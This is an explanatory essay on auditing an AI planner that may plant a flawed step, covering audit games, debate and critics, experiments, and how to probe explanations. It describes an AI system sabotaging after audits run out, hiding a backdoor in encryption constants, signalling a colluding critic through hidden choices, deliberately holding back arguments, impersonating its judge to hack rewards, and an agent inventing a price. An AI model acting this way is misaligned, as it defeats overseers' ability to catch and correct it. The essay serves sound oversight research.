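The result depends on what agents do when they are indifferent between lying and honesty. Many models assume that they choose whatever is best for the principal, but Das, Yu and Zhang assume that they settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. In one of their examples, half the agents are of a low type that earns 1, half are of a high type that earns 2, and the penalty for a false high report is 4. If the principal audits a fraction p of high reports, a low-type agent who lies expects 2 − 4p, which equals the payoff from honesty when p is 25%. At exactly 25%, everyone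 may lie, and the principal's payoff is 0.25. Just above 25%, everyone is honest, and the payoff is almost 1.875. No audit rate is optimal, because the principal can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% without reaching it. In practice, the principal should audit slightly more than the calculated threshold.

In the example with 100 agents, the principal needs more than 25 audits to make lying unprofitable. With fewer than 25, every agent claims the highest type. Doubling the penalty would halve this threshold.

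Das, Yu and Zhang prove, under two assumptions, that a principal gains nothing by waiting for the reports and then adjusting the audit rates, for instance by auditing more when suspiciously many agents claim the high type. The assumptions are that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments from one type to the next, and that each agent is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. Agents care only about the audit rates they end up facing, so an adaptive rule can't create an equilibrium that fixed rates couldn't. Under the penalty assumption, fixed rates can also get as close as the principal likes to the best result.

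The theorem has little relevance to a single planner that writes all 40 steps, because the planner controls the whole pattern of reports. It is more relevant to a company that audits thousands of independent agents, but if those agents are copies of one model, they may all change their behaviour together.

### Steps that arrive one at a time

An overseer who watches a run as it happens has to decide whether to audit each step before seeing the next. If the planner can tell when audits take place, it can count them and wait until the audit budget is used up before misbehaving.

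Von Stengel solved a game of this kind. The inspector has m inspections for n periods, and the other side can commit one violation per period. An inspection always exposes a violation in the same period, which ends the game, but the violator keeps what it gained from earlier ones. Getting caught costs b times what the violation would have earned. Define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

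The inspector should then inspect the next period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m).

If a plan has ten steps, the overseer has two audits, and b = 1 (the opponent loses as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding), then s(10, 2) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) = 1 + 9 = 10. The overseer therefore audits the first step with probability 10/56, or 17.9%. If it does, it has one audit left for nine steps and audits the next with probability 1/10. If it doesn't, it still has two audits for nine steps, and the probability rises to 9/46, or 19.6%.

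An even draw would audit each step with probability 20%. The formula gives the same figure when b is zero, but a penalty shifts audits towards the end because saving an audit preserves the threat of a penalty over the remaining steps. In the example, the overseer audits the last step 35.7% of the time. With 40 steps and five audits, the shift is small at the start: the first step is audited with probability 12.1%, compared with 12.5% under an even draw.

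The formula depends on how many steps and audits remain, but not on how many violations may have gone unnoticed, so an overseer can use it without knowing what happened in the steps it skipped. If the planner intends only one violation and has already succeeded, nothing the overseer does afterwards matters, so it may as well act as if the violation is still to come. With several intended violations, the rule stays the same because the penalty is proportional to the gain at stake, so the same audit probability balances the two. Von Stengel proves that, in a game of this form, the rule ignores past violations only if the penalty is proportional, and says he has no simpler intuition for the general result than the proof.

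That condition may not hold for AI systems. If the overseer withdraws the AI after any sabotage, the penalty is the same for small violations as for large ones. The best audit probability then depends on how much the planner has already got away with, which the overseer can't see. The mathematical model also assumes that the gain depends only on how many violations have succeeded, so it doesn't distinguish serious steps from ordinary ones.

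The overseer again gains from commitment. Suppose it loses 1 from a successful violation and 0.5 from a caught one. In the ten-step game with one intended violation, its expected loss is 0.89 if the two sides choose at the same time in each period. If the overseer commits to the same audit probabilities in advance, the planner behaves honestly while audits remain and violates only after they run out, which lowers the expected loss to 0.64. The overseer could lower it further by hiding which steps it has audited, or by auditing each step with a fixed probability so that the planner never sees the audits run out.

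Pacing also depends on what happens after the inspector catches a violation. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm that each day either dumps a truckload of toxic waste in a river or pays to dispose of it legally, which costs half the fine for dumping. If caught, the firm pays the fine and the game continues. In this game, the inspector should inspect with probability one half each day until the inspections run out. An inspector with only one inspection for 20 days therefore has an even chance of using it on the first day.

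### Why larger penalties can reduce audits instead of sabotage

In the inspection game at the start of this section, suppose the planner loses 90 points when caught instead of 10. The audit probability that makes it indifferent falls from 50% to 10%. The sabotage rate stays at 20%, because it depends only on how many points the overseer loses from an audit and from sabotage, which haven't changed. The overseer still loses 2 points on average. A heavier penalty makes the planner more cautious at any given audit rate, but the overseer responds by auditing less until the planner is as willing to sabotage as before.

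The result depends on the overseer deciding afresh each time whether to audit. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of the time, the planner stays honest and the overseer loses only about 0.2 points. Das, Yu and Zhang likewise find that larger penalties never hurt a principal that commits, since it can audit proportionally less often with the same deterrent effect.

People in laboratory experiments behave only partly as the equilibrium predicts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which inspectors did inspect less when punishment was heavier, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. In practice, an AI overseer risks using a severe penalty as an excuse to cut audits.

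Agarwal and colleagues looked for a similar effect in trained models. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The *solver* wrote Python code for a problem or declined to answer. The *auditor* read the code and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The researchers then ran the code on known tests and rewarded each model based on what both had done. They trained the two models in turn for 80 rounds.

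In one version, the rewards stayed fixed at plausible default values. As the solver improved, the auditor stopped auditing, and in a check midway through training it stayed silent 99.7% of the time. The defaults encouraged this, because the auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for staying silent about wrong code. This result therefore shows how easily training can produce an idle auditor, but not that the solver's penalties caused it.

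In another version, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards after each round, favouring those that had recently led to better results. Agarwal and colleagues gave the solver eight attempts at each of 200 held-out problems and counted how often it submitted wrong code.

| Training method | Share of attempts that submitted wrong code |
|---|---|
| Before the first full round of changing rewards | 61.9% |
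| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Much of the improvement came from declining hard problems. When the experimenters forced the final solver to answer everything, it failed 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems, so it tended to decline the ones that were harder for it. On 400 problems from another benchmark, it submitted wrong code 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, but it solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run. The errors were mostly failures of skill, and a saboteur would have no reason to decline a problem because it was hard.

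Agarwal and colleagues proposed a safeguard against the idle auditor but did not test it. A judge, such as a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes. The random answers are selected after the auditor has decided, and neither model can see the selection. If the share is 10%, every answer has at least a 10% chance of review even if the auditor flags nothing, and the judge can penalise the auditor for errors it let through. The overseer can also estimate how many errors get through by counting each reviewed answer from the unflagged group ten times, to account for the nine that were not reviewed.

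### What an AI system has to lose

During training, the obvious penalty is a lower reward, which makes the punished behaviour less likely whether or not the model understands why. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only in this sense. After training, a model that plans ahead might care about losing access to tools, being retrained or being withdrawn from use. It is uncertain how much a given model cares about these outcomes, so the size of the penalty is usually a guess.

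Frequent audits with a mild penalty can deter as much as rare audits with a severe one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) illustrates this with an applicant who could qualify for a loan by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by faking an asset report at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 points worse off than being accepted. A 5% chance of detection adds 0.1 to the cost of faking, for a total of 0.3, so faking still costs less than the credential. A 40% chance adds 0.8, for a total of 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

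They also give reasons not to rely on severe penalties. The law or the offender's means usually limit the penalty, and audits sometimes lead to false accusations. A firm that bears none of the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while someone weighing everyone's interests prefers milder penalties and more detection. An overseer of AI has a similar reason for restraint, because if withdrawing a model is the only penalty, people who depend on it will be reluctant to act on a doubtful finding.

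If a planner that gets caught loses f points on top of losing the plan, the overseer can deter sabotage of a step worth h points by auditing it with probability greater than h/(h + f). In the running example, five audits are enough to deter sabotage of any step when f is about 42, more than four times the gain from a serious step. The overseer then audits each serious step about 19% of the time and each ordinary step about 11%. These probabilities are close to those from the draw in proportion to size, which did badly when the planner had nothing to lose, because with a large penalty the required audit probability is roughly proportional to the harm. The penalty also deters a planner from planting many flaws, because each extra flaw puts the gains from all the others at risk.

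But if the possible gain is much larger than the penalty, deterrence requires near-certain detection. A planner that values success at 100 times the penalty would sabotage a step unless the overseer caught it more than 99% of the time. The gain could be that large if one success let the planner disable its monitors or copy itself beyond the overseer's reach, since no later penalty would then apply. A planner that expects its operators to replace it next week anyway may also lose little by being caught.

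Audits can still prevent harm in these cases by stopping a sabotaged step before it runs, and the equalising rule with no penalty is designed for that. If one of the eight serious steps could do 1,000 points of harm instead of 10, the rule would audit it 99.5% of the time and spread the remaining audits over the other steps. But if the overseer recognises only 80% of flaws, sabotaging that step does 200 points of expected harm even if the overseer always audits it.

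## Letting a second AI point to the flawed step

The selection rules so far choose steps before anyone has read the whole plan closely. A second AI system, which researchers call a *critic*, could read all 40 steps in a few minutes and point to the one that looks wrong. If the critic is capable and honest, one audit is enough, because the overseer only has to check that step. But the overseer has little more reason to trust the critic than to trust the planner, so the method has to work when either of them may be lying.

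### Questions the prover can't predict

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and someone else claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, flips a coin that nobody else can see to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The other person can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if the colours are the same, they have to guess because they can't see the coin, and would answer correctly in 20 rounds running only about once in a million attempts.

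This is a small interactive proof, with the colour-blind person as the weak *verifier* and the other person as the untrusted *prover*. A theorem from the early 1990s, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier with little computing time can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover writes out its argument once, in a long and very redundant form, and the verifier checks it by reading a few random places, without any conversation. The redundancy usually comes from polynomials. Suppose the planner has 40 numbers, one for each step. Exactly one polynomial of degree 39 or less passes through all of them, and the planner writes down its value at 4,000 points, including the original 40. Two different polynomials of degree 39 or less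 agree at no more than 39 points, so if the planner changes one of its 40 numbers, the value changes at 3,961 of the 4,000 points, or 99%.

The verifier has no correct record to compare this record with, so a full proof also lets the verifier randomly test whether the record comes from a single polynomial and whether the encoded steps follow the rules. The PCP theorem, also from the 1990s, shows that a verifier can catch a false proof at least half the time by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. Five such tests catch a false proof at least 96.9% of the time, even if the planner confines its sabotage to one step, while five random audits of a plan with one flaw catch the flaw 12.5% of the time.

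Nobody knows how to encode an ordinary plan this way, because the encoding needs an exact mathematical rule for what counts as a valid step. For a step such as "update the access settings", the only test is whether a competent person would accept it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats such judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that the verifier can query but not look inside. It cites a 2025 proof that no interactive proof works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. Avoiding this would require something like the source code of human judgement, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers implausible.

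Chen and colleagues construct proofs for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the 40-step plan would still work with any four steps flawed, a saboteur would have to plant at least five to make it fail, and auditing 14 steps at random would have a 90% chance of including one of them. But few plans would still work if one step deleted the only copy of an archive.

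### A critic names one step

*Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, replaces the missing mathematics with a second AI system that argues against the first. One version, *cross-examination*, works like this:

1. The planner writes out every step, with its inputs and its result, and seals the record.
2. The critic reads the record and either accepts it or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
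3. The overseer checks only that step, taking its inputs as given. If the step is wrong, the overseer rejects the plan. Otherwise the plan stands.

The overseer can accept the inputs to the step the critic picks without checking them, because a wrong final result must have a first wrong step. The inputs to that step are all correct, so the error is in the step itself, and an able critic will pick it.

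Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the overseer has to read. They model the computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. The planner claims that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. The critic answers with the number of one gate. The overseer reads that number, the gate's claimed value and its two inputs, so

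bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates (2²⁰), the overseer reads at most 23 bits, and doubling the circuit's size adds one more. The proof is short. If the true output is 1, the planner must have either written 1 at the output gate or made a mistake at some gate, and the critic can point to that mistake. If the planner's record is correct, every gate the critic could accuse will pass. The result is close to the best possible, since a function that depends on all n of its input bits requires the overseer to read at least log₂ n bits.

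The theorem makes the strong assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic always finds the error. It also assumes that they want opposite verdicts, so one of them always has a reason to expose it, that everyone knows the circuit in advance, and that the overseer never misjudges a gate. The count leaves out the length of the record, which someone has to write and the critic has to read. In the 40-step plan, six bits are enough to name a step, but examining it may still take an hour.

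A plan also differs from a circuit in that it can be harmful even when every step is sound, like the three modest permissions that together expose a database. A critic that may only object to single steps cannot report this kind of harm. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a similar problem in debates between people, where a dishonest debater could make true claims that were misleading as a whole. They added a question to each round about whether the claims supported the answer. An overseer can likewise let the critic object to a combination of steps, or to a missing one.

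Vague steps can also keep a flaw from being caught. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous claims and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to let the opponent question several copies of a debater, all taken from the moment it made the claim and unable to communicate with each other. If the debater hadn't settled the details in advance, its copies would contradict each other. Human debaters can only imitate this, for instance by playing in teams, but an overseer can restore a saved AI planner as often as needed. The critic could ask one copy who gains access after step 12 and another what step 30 assumes about access, then show the overseer any contradiction.

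### A critic that sometimes misses

Suppose the critic names a truly flawed step with probability c and otherwise names a sound one. The overseer audits the named step and draws the other four audits at random from the remaining 39. With one sabotaged step,

hit probability = c + (1 − c) × 4/39.

The last column below multiplies this by a 60% recognition rate to give the catch probability.

| Critic names a flawed step | Hit, one flaw | Hit, two flaws | Catch, one flaw, 60% recognition |
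|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.3% | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| 25% of the time | 32.7% | 39.8% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 55.1% | 59.9% | 33.1% |
| 80% | 82.1% | 83.9% | 49.2% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 54.6% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

When a plan has a single flaw, auditing the step the critic names is better than auditing a fifth random step if the critic is right more than once in 40 plans. The critic's explanation of what is wrong may also raise the recognition rate. If it raised the rate from 60% to 90% for correctly named steps, a critic that is right half the time would give a 48.1% chance of catching the flaw instead of 33.1%.

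The overseer can draw the other four audits from the eight serious steps alone. If it does this and recognises every flaw in the steps it audits, a critic that is right half the time limits the expected harm from one sabotaged step to 2.5 points, compared with 4.86 under the best rule without a critic. A flaw in an ordinary step does 5 points of harm half the time, and a flaw in a serious step does 10 points at most a quarter of the time. However, the comparison assumes that the critic is equally good at finding every kind of flaw, and a planner that knew which kinds the critic tends to miss would use those.

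### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination requires the planner to write out everything in steps small enough to check. For a large program, that could mean documenting how and why every part works. Debaters can avoid this by expanding only the part in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the programmer traces through it to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version is different. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

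This works only if the critic knows which part to dispute. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

The method starts with a claim that would support the wrong answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After ten claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, but neither debater knows which are false.

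Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used to test code-breaking. A quick calculation proves that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number, even if the ranges are split further.

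The judge can't reject every long argument that depends on all its steps being right, because honest arguments often do too. One honest argument in the experiments already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Even if someone is 99% sure of each of 40 steps, and any errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is only 67%. Checking individual steps may not distinguish an honest argument, in which every step is right, from a dishonest one, in which almost every step the judge checks will be right.

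A saboteur usually knows where it put the flaw, so its plan is not an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, but the critic may be just as unable to find the flaw. For example, a planner could choose the constants in an encryption routine so that anyone with a certain secret number can break it, and a critic of equal ability would see nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is not too large or because it takes many flaws to make it fail. If the critic can't locate a plan's flaw, the overseer can only spot-check steps at random.

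### Estimating the chance of a flaw instead of finding it

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. In their *prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, the critic becomes an *estimator* that only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover, here the planner, claims that the plan is sound. The estimator gives a probability that it is, and the prover's first reward is larger the higher that probability is.
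2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. If the new probabilities conflict with the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim.

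The prover's final reward is

direction × (verdict − estimate).

The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The direction is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low and −1 if it said too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in steps 3 and 5. Rewards grow each round so that exposing a lie late outweighs earlier losses.

Suppose the 40-step plan has one flaw and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which step it is in. The estimator can give the whole plan a 0% chance of being sound and each step a 97.5% chance. These figures are consistent, since exactly one step in 40 is bad. If the prover picks a step and says that 97.5% is too low, it gains 0.025 points 39 times in 40 and loses 0.975 once in 40, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

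A prover that knows where the flaw is could pick a different step and collect the 0.025 points every time. The proof deals with this by letting the estimator use the prover's abilities, in effect by running copies of it. In practice, the overseer would have to give the estimator that access, including access to any notes the planner made while hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can also be hard to tell from a dishonest one. If the plan is sound and the estimator falsely gives the same figures, the prover gains only 0.025 points, barely more than the obfuscating prover's average of zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

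If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, overturning the claim that most do would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. In the 40-step plan, one bad step ruins the plan, so ρ is 40. Someone could therefore be certain that the plan is bad while giving each step only a 2.5% chance of being the bad one.

If the argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. This is the safer mistake, but it means that an honest planner may be unable to get a sound plan approved. Much else remains unproved:

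- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't cover every individual plan.
- The proof establishes that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find such an estimator some other way.
- The estimator's work may grow as 2³ᑫ when the prover makes q smaller claims at once. For 40 claims that is more than 10³⁶, so the prover would have to split the plan into a few parts at a time.
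- An honest prover has to know the answer to every smaller claim, and the person at the end has to judge correctly.

Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it is an open question whether stability is a problem in practice and whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI systems.

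Li and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. The critic first calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive the planner's argument is to errors. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the planner loses. Otherwise the critic picks a smaller claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the process repeats for d levels. A false conclusion is exposed with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, even if the critic can't tell which claims are false. In the drug example, checking one random supporting study exposes a false majority claim at least a quarter of the time. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single bad study changes the result, and the critic can have the argument rejected.

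They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. For the 40-step plan, this means that one audit has about a 1 in 40 chance of exposing a single fatal flaw, the same as a random draw. A critic that can predict the overseer's verdicts without asking may do much better. If the critic can't predict them, the overseer does better to ask for a plan that no single step can ruin, for instance one with a second backup.

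### How much critics help in experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic built on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the strong model's defence of its answer. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to how well the judge assessed right answers and wrong ones.

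| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge, and the last two changes could easily be chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had verified fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but before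 relying on a critic, an overseer can test whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks what it says.

One critique provided nearly all the benefit. When both sides made further speeches, the verdict stayed the same in 94–99% of cases. This supports the simple procedure of a plan, one accusation and one audit. However, the errors were unintentional and the critic judged whole answers, so the results don't show how often a critic would find the sabotaged step in a plan.

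Debate also makes people's judgements more accurate, though not enough to be reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people on unfamiliar scientific topics. About half of the people started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, their accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups combined their answers by weighted voting, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance.

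Even the best human figure is far below the 90% target that Barnes and colleagues set. But the participants read short arguments about facts they couldn't look up, which is harder than examining a named step with its inputs and records.

Critics may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy later fell even as its rewards rose. Adding a critic prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about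 45% of the gap.

### False accusations

In the theorem, a false accusation always fails because the overseer checks the gate and finds it correct. A person or a weak AI judge, however, may believe a persuasive critic. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. Limiting objections to between 50 and 150 words solved this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic still quibbled over the wording of problems. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

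When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the other model of misreading the question. Letting the accused model reply made the weakened judge more reliable. A reply did not help the normal judge, so it seems worth adding only when the overseer has trouble checking the accusation directly.

False accusations do the most damage when sabotage is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans contain one sabotaged step each, and the critic accuses one step in every plan. It names the right step in half of the sabotaged plans. The overseer recognises 80% of real flaws and wrongly upholds 10% of accusations against sound steps. Based on the accused steps alone, the overseer rejects 45 sabotaged plans, five of them for the wrong reason, and 90 unsabotaged plans, which make up two-thirds of all rejections. If the critic accused no step in nine out of ten unsabotaged plans,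 the overseer would reject only nine unsabotaged plans.

Penalizing failed accusations encourages this restraint. If the critic earns 10 points for an accusation that the overseer upholds and loses 1 for one that fails, it gains on average by accusing a step whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 11. If it loses 10, the chance must be better than even. The penalty shouldn't be too large, because Agarwal and colleagues' auditor lost points for false alarms but none for silence, and it stopped auditing almost entirely. Barnes and Christiano used a mild version in which debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose the next point of dispute.

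### When the planner and the critic cooperate

The guarantees also fail if the critic isn't trying to expose the planner. It could accept a plan it has identified as bad, or waste the audit by pointing to a sound step. This is most worrying when the two are copies of one model, which makes the critic as capable as the planner but may also give it the same aims. Chen and colleagues object to debate partly because it relies on one of the two systems being truthful.

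The planner could even signal to the critic which steps not to flag. UK AISI points out that most requests for code or research advice have a huge number of acceptable answers. A planner can hide a message in its choice among them without making anything in the plan look wrong. Preventing the two systems from talking to each other doesn't stop this, because the critic has to read the plan.

The usual defence during training is to give the planner and critic opposed rewards, so that the critic gains whenever the planner loses. Kenton and colleagues tested this with one model in both roles and the weakened judge. They told the planner to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Training overrode the planner's instructions, and its accuracy recovered to roughly the level of ordinary debate. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge became less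 reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model following an instruction has no lasting aim of its own to protect.

A model with such an aim might hold back deliberately. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe debaters that never try certain good counterarguments, so that training can't reinforce those arguments and people never learn of them. They suggest training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. They say nobody yet has a robust way to rule this behaviour out, and they limit their argument to settings where a few bad outputs do little harm, which excludes plans that one sabotaged step could turn into a disaster.

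Random audits provide some protection that doesn't depend on the critic. If the critic always accuses a sound step, the four random audits still include the flawed step in 10.3% of plans with a single flaw, so the overseer has a 90% chance of auditing at least one flawed step within 22 sabotaged plans. Finding a flaw in a plan where the critic accused the wrong step is evidence against both systems, but it doesn't prove collusion, because an honest critic also misses flaws.

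The overseer can also add a weaker critic that it has more reason to trust, perhaps an older model from another developer. Suppose a plan has one flawed step, which the strong critic names 90% of the time if it is honest and never if it colludes, while the weak critic names it 25% of the time. The overseer audits one step named by each critic and three chosen at random. If the strong critic is honest and the two critics miss flaws independently, the overseer has a 93.1% chance of auditing the flawed step. If the strong critic colludes, the chance is 30.9%, less than two percentage points below the 32.7% the overseer would get from using only the weak critic and four random audits.

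## Asking for an explanation and judging it

No matter how the overseer picks a step, the audit can fail if they don't see what is wrong with it. The examples so far have mostly assumed that the overseer recognizes a flaw 60% to 100% of the time. Experiments in which people review AI work usually find lower rates, and the rate depends heavily on what the reviewer asks for and how they check the answer.

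### What to ask for

A planner asked only to "explain step 27" can write a fluent paragraph that reads the same whether or not the step is sabotaged. It is better to ask for specific claims that could turn out to be false.

| Ask the planner for | How the overseer can check the answer |
|---|---|
| The step's purpose and the task requirement it serves | Leave the step out of a test run and see whether that requirement fails |
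| Every input and where it came from | Open the original source instead of the planner's summary |
| The alternatives it rejected, and why | Try the most obvious alternative |
| The assumptions it made and anything it looked for but didn't find | Compare the assumptions with the instructions, and repeat a search |
| What the overseer would observe if the step were wrong | Look for it |
| Evidence that doesn't rest on the planner's word | Rerun a calculation, read a record or run a proof checker |

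People often overlook missing information unless something draws their attention to it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used a web-browsing agent to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three of the six users noticed. If the agent had been required to list what it hadn't found, the list would have either included the youth price or been false.

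The overseer can test some explanations but can only judge whether others are plausible. The overseer can rerun a calculation or look up a quoted source. A computer can check a formal proof, though the overseer still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. But if a planner writes that 1,000 training examples are enough, the overseer can only judge whether that is plausible until someone tries 10,000.

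A rerun with a changed step needs a control, which is a rerun without the change. In *ReplayRCA* (unrelated to the similarly named *REPLAYAUDIT*), Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI models diagnose failed agent runs in a simulated online shop. They restored each run to the moment before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue. As a control, they also let it continue from the same point with its original action. When they picked the step at random and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. An overseer who changed a step and saw one rerun succeed could easily credit the change for a success that was due to luck.

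In one of these runs, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Most of the models proposed a better email, and nearly all the continuations then succeeded. Another model proposed changing the refund issued one step earlier. None of the five continuations with the changed refund succeeded, compared with three of five when the agent repeated its original action.

### A request, an evasive answer and a follow-up

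Suppose the 40-step plan moves a company's customer records to a new server. The overseer draws step 27, which gives the copying program permission to read and change every file the company stores. The overseer asks why the program needs such broad access, what narrower permission the planner considered, and what would go wrong if the program had only that permission.

The planner answers that broad access is standard for this kind of work, that narrower permissions often cause failures partway through, and that its own test of the step succeeded. All of this may be true, but it could be just as true if the planner had requested the permission for another purpose. The answer doesn't name any file outside the customer folder that the program must open. The test shows that the program works with broad access, but doesn't show that the program needs that access.

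The overseer follows up by asking the planner to list every folder the program must open and to identify the first operation that would fail if the program could open only the customer folder. The planner answers that the program would first fail when reading a settings file in a shared folder. The overseer records this prediction, then runs the program twice on a test copy of the system, once with each permission. Both runs finish and copy the same records, so the planner's reason was wrong.

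The overseer still doesn't know whether the planner lied or misjudged what the program needed. But the narrower permission is enough, so the overseer can require it and check the rest of the plan more closely. If the restricted run had failed at the settings file, the planner's reason would have been partly right, but the overseer could have granted access to that file alone.

The overseer should set a limit on follow-ups in advance, because each extra round gives the planner another chance to find a story the overseer will accept. If the planner hasn't provided anything testable after one or two follow-ups, the overseer can count the step as failed, as financial auditors do when a document is missing. This will sometimes penalise an honest planner that made a sensible choice it can't justify with evidence.

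### How often people notice a bad step

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find flaws that standard checks miss. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to write the code for six short Python tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code had a flaw but passed the checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

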